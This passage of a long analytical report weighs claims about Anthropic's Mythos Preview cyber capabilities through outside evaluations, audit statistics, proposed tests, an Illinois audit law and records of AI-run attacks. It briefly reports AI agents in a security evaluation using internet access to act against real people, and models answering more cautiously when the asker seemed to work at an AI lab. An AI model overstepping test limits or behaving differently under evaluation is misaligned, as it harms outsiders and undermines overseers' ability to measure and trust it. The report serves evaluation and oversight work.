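| Lee and Brumley: V8 | Equal turns, unequal cost | Access by agreement; Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd | Strong support for claim 2 and for claim 4 on exploits |

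Lee and Brumley's results give some support to claim 3, that the model needs little human help, because their models worked without coaching in the main test. Mozilla's experience suggests the opposite, since its staff had to build and tune a whole process around the model. None of these experiments tests claim 5, because finding or exploiting a flaw during a test does not show how often criminals would succeed with the same model.

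## Specify the independent tests that would settle the dispute

By June 2026, outsiders had good evidence that Mythos Preview could build exploits and mixed evidence that it was better than other models at finding flaws. Most of that evidence came from companies with something to sell or from testers who got access from Anthropic. Anyone waiting for better evidence, or able to ask for it, should consider how much of each result they would have to take on trust.

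A result that anyone can check requires the least trust. A test that an outside body runs with published methods requires more, because readers rely on the tester's competence and honesty. An audit of the company's own findings requires still more, because readers also rely on the company to have handed over a fair selection. Testimony from the company's partners requires the most, because readers usually cannot inspect any of the work. This ranking does not account for relevance, and even a result that is beyond doubt can concern the wrong claim.

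### A result anyone can check

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The problem, one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that it can. Their proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

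A computer program has checked that every step of this proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so mathematicians do not have to trust OpenAI to know that the reasoning is sound. People still have to read the theorem, because the program does not check whether it states what they wanted proved. In this case, they need to notice that it includes an outside force. On 20 November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no such force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

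The proof checker could not show who deserved the credit. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Alpöge, who is at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. The proof contains no record of where the idea came from, so outsiders have to weigh the two sides' accounts.

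A patched software flaw comes close to the same standard. Developers can compare the old and new code to confirm that the OpenBSD flaw was real, without having to trust Anthropic. But claim 3, that Mythos Preview found the flaw without help, is harder to check. Like the dispute over credit, it concerns how the work was done, and most of the evidence is in Anthropic's own logs.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

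The best outside test of Mythos Preview in April came from the British government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

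Each challenge tests only a few skills, but a real break-in can take dozens of steps across many machines. The Institute therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack skills safely. The range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the Institute estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones, and the original tests used a standard harness with common security tools.

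Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6, which also had ten attempts.

Three completions against none is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the two models were equally good, and three of the 20 attempts were going to succeed whichever model made them. The chance that all three would be Mythos Preview's is:

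> 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18 ≈ 0.105

Opus 4.6 could just as easily have had all three, and including that possibility doubles the figure to about 0.21. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. If the models were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance.

The average number of steps provides little separate evidence because it mostly reflects the same three attempts. The ten attempts averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total, and the three completed ones account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6's 16. Even if those seven all stopped at the same point, the ten results would have a standard deviation of about seven steps. If Opus 4.6's results varied as much, the six-step gap would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical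 significance.

In May the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and got a much clearer result. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had completed it in none of 10, and the difference has a p-value of about 0.01. The new version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The first version had got stuck in that range's ordinary office systems.

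The May result is probably the better guide to the model that Anthropic announced, because Epoch AI found that Glasswing's participants had received the stronger of two versions. But it does not establish that Mythos Preview was the best model available. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the difference between that and Mythos Preview's six completions has a p-value of about 0.37.

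By then, the Institute's shorter tasks had become too easy to measure the lead. The Institute estimates the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. That length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview was well above the trend. But it completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even under a tight token limit, so nobody could tell how much harder a task it could complete.

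The ranges were also easier than most real targets because they had no active defenders and setting off alarms did not count against the model. The Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given a way in. That supports claims 2 and 3, about working exploits and little human help, but it doesn't show that the model could attack a large bank, which has people watching its network.

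A harder range followed in December. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy network has stronger security and no route planted by its designers. The two Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. A model with an even chance on each attempt would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so luck is not a plausible explanation. However, the Institute had switched off the model's safeguards, a setup error had given the model a head start, and there was still no security team watching.

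### The audit of Glasswing's findings

On 22 May, Anthropic published the first large audit of what Mythos Preview had found. The model had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated as high or critical severity. People had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Six outside security firms did most of these assessments, and Anthropic did a small number itself.

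| Result of the assessment | Findings | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not confirmed as real | 165 | 9.4% |

The audit strongly supports claim 1, that the model finds unknown flaws, because about nine in ten of the reports described something real. Its severity ratings were less accurate, since more than a third of the flaws the model rated as serious were less severe or not real.

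Anthropic then applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection is valid if the 1,752 were a random sample, or if the firms chose them in a way unrelated to whether the findings were serious. In that case, the sample is large enough to keep sampling error small, and the true total should be between about 3,750 and 3,990.

Anthropic's post did not say how it chose the 1,752 reports for review. It may have had good reason not to choose them at random, since a company that wants to protect people would send the most alarming reports first. If only 30% of the remaining 4,450 were serious, the total would be about 2,430. Only the count of 1,094 that people had already confirmed requires no assumption about the sample. The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out any serious flaws among the 16,817 findings that the model had rated lower.

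Duplicates also inflate the count. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger in November. If the same share of the projected 3,900 were duplicates, about 3,000 distinct flaws would be left. A duplicate report usually describes a real flaw, so Anthropic's reported true-positive rate could rise to 94.2% while duplicates piled up, though VulnCheck thought this odd. Readers need the count without duplicates to know how many flaws the model discovered.

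Schneier was suspicious of the whole update. He wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was in effect saying "trust us". One of his reasons was that developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic addressed this in the update itself, saying that many reports were recent, that it was probably missing some patches, and that volunteer maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

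A low number of patches is poor evidence that the flaws are imaginary, because a real flaw can wait a long time for a busy volunteer to fix it. Later figures also somewhat weaken Anthropic's explanation. The company expected many more patches soon, but its November figures list 629 fixes for 5,087 reported flaws of all severities, or only about 12%. That is slightly below the share of serious flaws fixed in May, though many of the reports were again recent.

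Anthropic's statement that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average is also hard to interpret. Such an average normally includes only patched flaws, and most of the serious flaws were still unpatched.

Schneier's complaint about secrecy is stronger. Readers could not see the individual verdicts, the rules for rating severity or the selection method, and Anthropic could have published the rules and the method without helping any attacker. The audit is more trustworthy than Anthropic's own count because it involved outside firms, but those firms assessed findings that Anthropic gave them.

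The audit also does not test claim 4, because no other model searched the same projects. Manual review was also too slow to keep up with the findings. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that, by October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but manually reviewed only about 6,000. It had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had agreed to receive them, leaving much of the checking to those maintainers.

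### What the partners reported

The same update relied on partners for its largest number. Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

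Cloudflare gains little by admitting to 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, so the number is believable. The comparison with human testers is much less useful without the two rates, or without knowing who the testers were and what they were looking for.

Readers should look up the original whenever a company quotes a partner or tester. Anthropic accurately quoted XBOW as calling Mythos Preview a "significant step up over all existing models", but left out XBOW's finding that the model was no longer the best when every model had the same budget. Mozilla's testimony is worth more than most because Firefox is open-source, so outsiders can inspect many of the fixes.

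### Tests for the claims still open

The evidence left four questions open: how many of the secret findings are real and new, whether the model finds flaws better than its rivals, whether its attacks work against defended systems, and how much expert help it needs. A good test could answer each of them. The numbers below are suggestions, and their exact values matter less than both sides accepting them before anyone sees a result.

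Anthropic's ledger of hashes makes a much better audit of the secret findings possible. An outside body would pick 400 of Mythos Preview's entries at random, and Anthropic would have to hand over the documents that match their hashes. Reviewers whom Anthropic had not chosen would count the duplicates, the harmless flaws and the false alarms separately. With 400 entries, the sampling error would be at most about five percentage points either way. Claim 1 would fail if fewer than half the entries were real, new and worth fixing.

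The comparison with rivals needs code that none of the models has seen, so companies would have to lend private programs that no AI tool had scanned. Each model would search 40 whole programs with no hints and the same budget. It would search them once in a common harness and once in a harness tuned by its developer, because the two setups measure different things. Reviewers would check every report without knowing which model had written it, and the cost of checking a model's false alarms would come out of its budget.

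Claim 4 is that Mythos Preview is "much better", so the testers also have to decide what "much" means. They could require Mythos Preview to find at least 50% more serious flaws than the best rival available in April 2026, with a 95% interval that excludes a tie. Developers would have to keep their April models available for the test, because comparing Mythos Preview with a newer rival would not test Claim 4.

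Testing attacks on defended systems requires a range like Zero Energy with a security team on duty. The defenders should have the monitoring tools of an ordinary bank and be able to remove the intruder, which would end the attempt. Some attempts should start outside the network, because a model that starts inside doesn't have to break in. Experienced human testers should attack the same range, to check the British authorities' statement in May that frontier models already outperformed skilled practitioners.

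The range test also needs enough attempts. Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate is 30% and an older model's is zero. The table shows the chance that a test would detect this difference at the usual significance level.

| Attempts by each model | Successes needed against none | Chance of reaching that number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 15% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% |
| 30 | 6 | 92% |

The Institute's April test, with ten attempts each, would probably have missed a real difference of that size. Thirty attempts each would have been about right. Claim 2 would hold up if the model regularly reached its target before the defenders stopped it, say in at least three of 30 attempts.

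The last test is a randomised trial with people. Anthropic's story of engineers who woke up to a finished exploit came from inside an AI company, where they had colleagues and good tools nearby. A trial could give 80 people with no security training the same practice targets and one day to work. Half would use Mythos Preview in a simple harness, and half would use the best public model from April. No expert could help them, and the testers would log every instruction. If fewer than one in ten people using Mythos Preview succeeded, claim 3 would look doubtful. If both groups did well, claim 3 would hold but claim 4 would look weaker.

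None of these tests could settle claim 5, which needs evidence from records of attacks.

The testers should publish their criteria before they start. Someone who tries five independent measures and reports the best one has a 23% chance of finding a "significant" difference between two identical models. Anthropic and Aisle should also write down the results they expect.

### Who can run such tests

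The AI Security Institute is the most obvious candidate to run these tests. It has no model to sell, it received Mythos Preview when almost nobody else had it, and it can test models with their safeguards off. But it depends on companies for that access. Its first published results on Zero Energy covered only OpenAI's models, although it expected to test other developers' models later.

Realistic tests can also hurt people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident, reported in August, in which AI agents used their internet access to act against real people outside the test. The Institute paused its riskiest security tests and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after restricting internet access, starting to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidering their design. The trial with defended networks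 would need the same precautions, even if they make it slightly less realistic.

Private researchers have more access than they did in April. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing and its programme for vetted security professionals into three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that vetted teams can use models with reduced safeguards. A university or security company with such access could run the comparison on unseen code. However, Anthropic still decides who gets access, and a researcher who hopes to keep it has a reason to soften any criticism. An agreement that guarantees access until the results are out, and gives the company no veto over publication, would remove much of that pressure.

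In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a closer arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with about as much access as the companies' own risk teams, and could publish what they found. Krywko collected several objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thought that evaluators who go for drinks with the staff would find it hard to criticise them. He also warned that a million documents are useless to auditors who can't question the people who wrote them.

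Amodei wanted Anthropic to be able to redact sensitive information, but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thought that any right to redact defeated the purpose. His position goes too far for security research, since an unpatched flaw has to stay secret for a while. A better rule would let a third party decide disputed redactions and never let a company hide the number of attempts, successes and false alarms.

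Models can complicate a test by responding differently depending on who is asking. Krywko also describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI labs. The effects were small on average, but evaluators should avoid identifying themselves to the models.

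Even a convincing test may change little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It identified 179 findings of significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) the company gave no specific and proportionate public response. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the share they ignored is probably lower, but outsiders cannot tell which problems were fixed. The study found only one case in which a finding led to binding action by policymakers.

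### What Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois will be the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, applies to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have extra duties. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A developer that becomes large later has 90 days to hire one. California and New York have similar laws but don't require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

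Under the independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

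The auditor will report whether large developers have complied with the law, which will require them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. For an announcement like Mythos Preview's, an auditor could discover that the company had skipped a test required by its own plan, but would not have to repeat the company's tests or run them on a rival's model. A company whose plan sets an easy test can pass the audit with weak evidence.

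The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out part of the Mythos dispute. It covers a cyberattack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An equally destructive attack in which a criminal gang closely directed the model would seem to fall outside the definition.

The Act bars the developers it covers, whatever their size, from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Legislators probably had in mind companies that play down a danger, but the wording also covers exaggeration, so the clause could matter to people who suspect companies of hype. Auditors must check compliance with this part of the Act, so from 2028 an auditor could ask a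 large developer for the evidence behind an alarming announcement. The public might see only a redacted version of the answer.

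## Compare the predicted harm with records of attacks

Claim 5 is that attackers with a model like Mythos Preview would cause much more harm. Judging it requires field evidence, meaning records of attacks, patches and losses outside tests. By early December 2026, eight months after the announcement, attackers were using AI to carry out whole break-ins. But the best-documented cases fell well short of the disaster the most worried people expected, and none is known to have involved Mythos Preview.

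### Why a working exploit is not yet a harm

An attacker needs access to a capable model, money to run it, a reason to attack and a target within reach. Defenders can also patch the flaw or notice the intruder. The harm a better model adds depends on what was limiting the attacker.

A ransomware gang that breaks into 20 companies a month but has only enough people to negotiate with ten would earn nothing extra from an AI model that doubled its break-ins. A gang that could negotiate with ten victims but breaks into only five would double its income with the same model. Kaiser's remark that criminals were already very good without AI is a reason to expect a small effect, but only for gangs that already have as many victims as they can negotiate with.

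The low number of attacks recorded this spring is weak evidence of what criminals would have done with Mythos Preview, because the most obvious limit on its use in April was access. It is still some evidence, because anyone could use GPT-5.5, which performed nearly as well on several tests.

### The spring predictions in checkable form

Hardly anyone quoted in the spring gave a number or a date. Grading their predictions means giving each one an outcome and a deadline without making it much stronger than what the speaker said. If the speaker gave no deadline, one year is reasonable.

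| Who | Prediction in checkable form |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | By April 2027, attackers with such models push losses well above the earlier trend |
| Andrew Bailey, Bank of England, April | By April 2027, attackers use such a model to get through the defences of several major institutions |
| British financial authorities, May | Attackers use AI to break in faster and more cheaply than skilled people can |
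| Wendy Whitmore, Palo Alto Networks, April | A catastrophic AI-related attack happens by 31 December 2026 |
| Practitioners in Insurance Journal, May | Such models do not immediately let criminals do what they could not do before, so attacks show no clear jump by the end of June |
| Cynthia Kaiser, Halcyon, May | Most attacks in 2026 still do not rely on AI |
| Justin Elze, TrustedSec | The time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks keeps shrinking |
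| Nick Adam, State Street, May | By May 2027, criminals can run capable models without rare expertise or expensive equipment |

Whitmore works in the security industry and made the most alarming prediction, so the two camps were not simply officials and practitioners. The table leaves out Evans's complaint because he was judging the evidence available in May, and later attacks cannot show that he misjudged it.

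### Exploited flaws in the first half of the year

The most detailed record of the months around the announcement is VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). The company, which sells data about exploited flaws, found evidence that attackers had started exploiting 495 flaws between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45%, so the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

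The 10% rise could easily be due to chance. If attacks on different flaws begin independently, a gap as large as the one between 450 and 495 would occur about one time in seven even if the underlying rate had not changed. Only 12 of the 26 weeks came after the announcement, and attackers often take months or years to use a flaw, as VulnCheck acknowledged.

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the drop seems to come mainly from flaws that attackers took more than a month to use. About 200 new flaws came under attack within a month, much the same as in 2024 and 2025, and the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. A large increase in new flaws can also lower the median without attackers getting faster, because more of the flaws they can choose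 from are recent.

VulnCheck also traced 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. They had used only one of the 126 published flaws credited to Anthropic. If attackers used flaws at a rate of 1.4%, there would be a 47% chance of their using one or none in a group of 126, so this result does not show that Anthropic's flaws were less dangerous than others.

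Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. The 1.3% exploitation rate is weak support for that view because it covers only the 1,061 flaws that somebody found with AI and took credit for. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI will not report it, so the rate measures how often attackers used researchers' finds, not how often they used AI.

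Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) recorded a much larger rise. In the first eight months of 2026, Google counted about 18 exploited flaws a month, compared with 10.5 the year before, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Zero-days averaged 11 a month but reached 22 in August. Google counted far fewer flaws than VulnCheck, and its period included July and August, so the two results can both be right.

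Most of the increase Google reported came from flaws that developers had already patched. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that attackers may be using AI to study patches and quickly turn them into exploits. In one example from February, before Mythos Preview, a group attacked a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week. A security firm's AI agent had found the flaw. The discovery was meant to help defenders, but it also helped attackers who moved faster than the people installing the patch.

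### Attacks in which AI did the work

The security writer Daniel Miessler collects published reports of attacks in which someone used AI, or credibly seems to have. His dataset, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 such attacks since January 2023 as of its 17 November update.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
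| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

In the remaining cases, AI only assisted a person, for example by cloning an executive's voice for a scam call, so the total of 289 attacks overstates the number of break-ins by AI.

Google reported one of the best-known cases on 11 May. Criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, which let them bypass its two-factor login. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported that they had planned to use it on a mass scale, but their own errors probably got in the way. Google told the developers, who issued a patch. The case shows that within five weeks of Anthropic's announcement, criminals were trying what the company had warned of, and that a working exploit can lead to little or no harm.

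*Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites from 25 September. The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere, without further work from the hacker. The model fees came to about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in, excluding the hacker's time and other costs. In October, another autonomous attack reached the accounts of 1.4% of users of the coding platform OpenCode, some of whom lost as much as $1,700.

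A larger campaign had begun at the end of August. Ezra and Zhang (2026) relayed an investigation of it by the security company GreyNoise in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, a newsletter article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A single operator used a few hundred agents to attack print-management servers through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours, and the campaign reached 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. In October, attackers began trying to exploit two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs most websites, before the fix was released.

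Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reported that the security company Rapid7 found that AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter. A Rapid7 vice president said that the boom in AI-driven discovery was real but that AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". The 8% is compatible with Miessler's 45% because he counts only attacks that involved AI. If both figures applied to the same attacks, AI would be doing the attack work in about 4% of them.

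Other counts are weaker evidence of harm. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reported 8,427 exposed control panels for an AI hacking tool, most of which appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub. That is good evidence that people can get such tools, but not that they have hurt anyone with them. The amount of published exploit code is an even worse measure of harm. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that AI had increased that amount, but that fakes were common and many of the projects contained no exploit.

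### What these records can bear

Miessler counts reports, which depend on what people notice and choose to publish. If attackers carried out 1,000 AI-assisted attacks every year, and the share reported rose from 8% to 18%, his dataset would show almost exactly the same growth. Since April, investigators have had more reason to look for AI, and journalists have had more reason to write about it.

The rise from 16% to 45% is more likely to reflect some growth in AI-run attacks than a change in reporting alone. Reporting could explain the whole rise only if publishers had become about four times as likely to report an attack that AI carried out, relative to one in which it only assisted. That is possible, since an autonomous attack makes a better story, but it would be a large change in one year.

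Investigators often infer that an attack used AI. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) grades 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed. In another 110, a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code, and in 33 the evidence was thin. Only 57 cases had reports from two or more independent publishers. Miessler says he has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. The missed attacks would include any in which the attackers removed the traces of AI from their code.

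Even a confirmed case may not help test a claim about Mythos Preview, because the attacker may have used a different model. The reports name a model in only 119 cases. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), Google did not identify the model in its May case, but said it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The hacker who broke into Deere used DeepSeek and Claude Code, and the operator who attacked the print servers used a cheap open-weight model.

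AI-enabled attacks had also been growing before Anthropic's announcement. In February, CrowdStrike found that they had nearly doubled in a year (Palmer, 2026, *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*). This supports Schneier's objection to treating one company's model as the turning point. It should not reassure a bank, though, because it means attackers could do this much with weaker models.

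Early patching could have hidden part of the danger by leaving criminals fewer flaws to exploit. Alspach (2026) reports in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that the announcement prompted many businesses to mobilise immediately. In *Disclosed CVEs*, Emberson (2026) counted about 1,300 serious flaws disclosed by notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

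But patching was probably too slow to explain most of the gap between predicted and recorded attacks. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reported Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws on their systems that attackers were already known to use, and that fixing them was taking longer. Attackers would therefore still have had plenty of unpatched flaws to use.

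### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Decoy servers can show whether attacks have increased or only reports of them. Security companies put these machines on the internet to attract attackers, and the machines record every attempt against them, whether or not anyone writes about it. VulnCheck and Amazon run them. The owners would have to set up the decoys the same way before and after April, and publish the number of attacks and the time from a flaw's disclosure to the first attempt to exploit it.

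To measure the effect of early patching, researchers could compare software that Glasswing's participants searched early with similar software that they did not search. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Attacks on decoys | Exploited flaws in searched software | Exploited flaws in other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reporting increased | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| AI strengthened attackers and early patching did little | Up | Up | Up by about as much |
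| AI strengthened attackers and early patching helped | Up | Flat, or up slightly | Up |

Suppose attackers used 40 flaws in each group in the six months before the announcement, and 44 in the searched group and 64 in the other a year later. Without early patching, the searched group would probably have reached about 64 too, so patching prevented the use of about 20 flaws. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups were on similar trends beforehand. Researchers would have to check this, because Anthropic chose its partners for the importance of their software. If attackers gave up on the searched software and moved to the other group, patching would look more effective than it was.

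This comparison would not show whether attackers needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. To test that, investigators could rebuild a victim's network as a cyber range and see whether older models can repeat the attack. They would also need figures for losses, such as insurance claims from a fixed group of customers, because the number of exploited flaws is a poor measure of damage. The operator in August needed only two flaws to reach 395 organisations.

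### Grades in early December 2026

| Who | Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: losses well above trend | More AI-run attacks, but no reliable total for losses | Undetermined |
| Bailey: several major institutions | No such case among the well-documented ones | Undetermined |
| British authorities: faster and cheaper | First break-in within four hours; about $50 in model fees per victim | Supported |
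| Whitmore: catastrophe by the end of the year | Hundreds of victims, but nothing close to a catastrophe | Undetermined until 31 December |
| Practitioners: no immediate jump | 10% more exploited flaws in the first half, within chance | Supported, though criminals lacked Mythos Preview |
| Kaiser: most attacks without AI | AI had an operational part in 8% of tracked reports | Supported |
| Elze: less time to patch | Median down from 120 to 80 days; faster use of patched flaws | Supported, but AI's share of the effect is undetermined |
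| Adam: barriers fall quickly | One operator, a cheap open-weight model and hundreds of agents | Supported |

None of the predictions was rated "contradicted", partly because so few were specific enough to be proven wrong. Whitmore took the biggest risk by naming a date. Her prediction will probably turn out wrong if "catastrophic" means harm on the scale set by the Illinois law.

The calmer side's predictions held up partly because they were about the near future. Insurance Journal's headline in May called fears of unfettered hacking "overstated", and the figures to the end of June support that. The headline looks worse as a forecast for the whole year, because a lone operator with a cheap model broke into hundreds of organisations in the autumn.

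The alarmed side's predictions mostly run until April 2027, and people have since made new ones. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *The Hackening* that many people at a small conference expected the internet to become "a severely hostile place" within six to twelve months, or by October 2027 at the latest. They will need to agree on what would count as severely hostile before anyone can grade that prediction.

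## Combine the evidence and decide what to do before the dispute is settled

No attacker is known to have used Mythos Preview, so records of attacks are poor evidence of how good the model was. The tests are better evidence, but they support different conclusions. Bayes' rule, a result from probability theory, can be used to combine them. The claim to judge is a version of claim 4: that in April 2026, Mythos Preview was clearly better than other available models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

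### Bayes' rule with odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 80% means odds of 4. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

> new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To see why, imagine 200 announcements, half of them true. Suppose outside testers praise the model in 60 of the 100 true cases and 30 of the 100 false ones. Praise is then twice as likely when the announcement is true, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Of the 90 announcements with praised models, 60 are true and 30 are false, so learning of the praise raises the odds that an announcement is true from 1 to 2. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which is about 67%.

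Past announcements supported a starting probability of 0.5 for this claim, so the calculation starts at even odds. The ratios are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 | 50% |
| Anthropic's announcement | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Aisle's test of small models | 0.8 | 1.6 | 62% |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 2 | 3.2 | 76% |
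| Outside comparisons by XBOW and ExploitBench | 3 | 9.6 | 91% |
| cURL scan | 0.7 | 6.7 | 87% |
| Firefox scan | 2.5 | 16.8 | 94% |

The announcement gets a likelihood ratio of 2 because Anthropic was almost certain to publish impressive results if the claim was true, while a company with an ordinary improvement might have done so half the time. Aisle's results get 0.8 because small models would probably have done well with the hints they were given, whether or not Mythos Preview was far ahead. Fort's later scanner, which worked without hand-picked code, is a reason to go slightly below 0.8.

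The AI Security Institute was independent. But luck could explain Mythos Preview's lead in April, and the test was not mainly about finding unknown flaws, so 2 is enough.

The outside comparisons get the highest ratio, 3, because the large lead in building browser exploits would be surprising if the models were about equal. Ziegler also found Mythos Preview "substantially better than prior models at finding vulnerability candidates". The ratio is no higher because GPT-5.5 did better at finding web flaws on a fixed budget, according to SecurityWeek's report on the same tests. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also mentioned outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as powerful.

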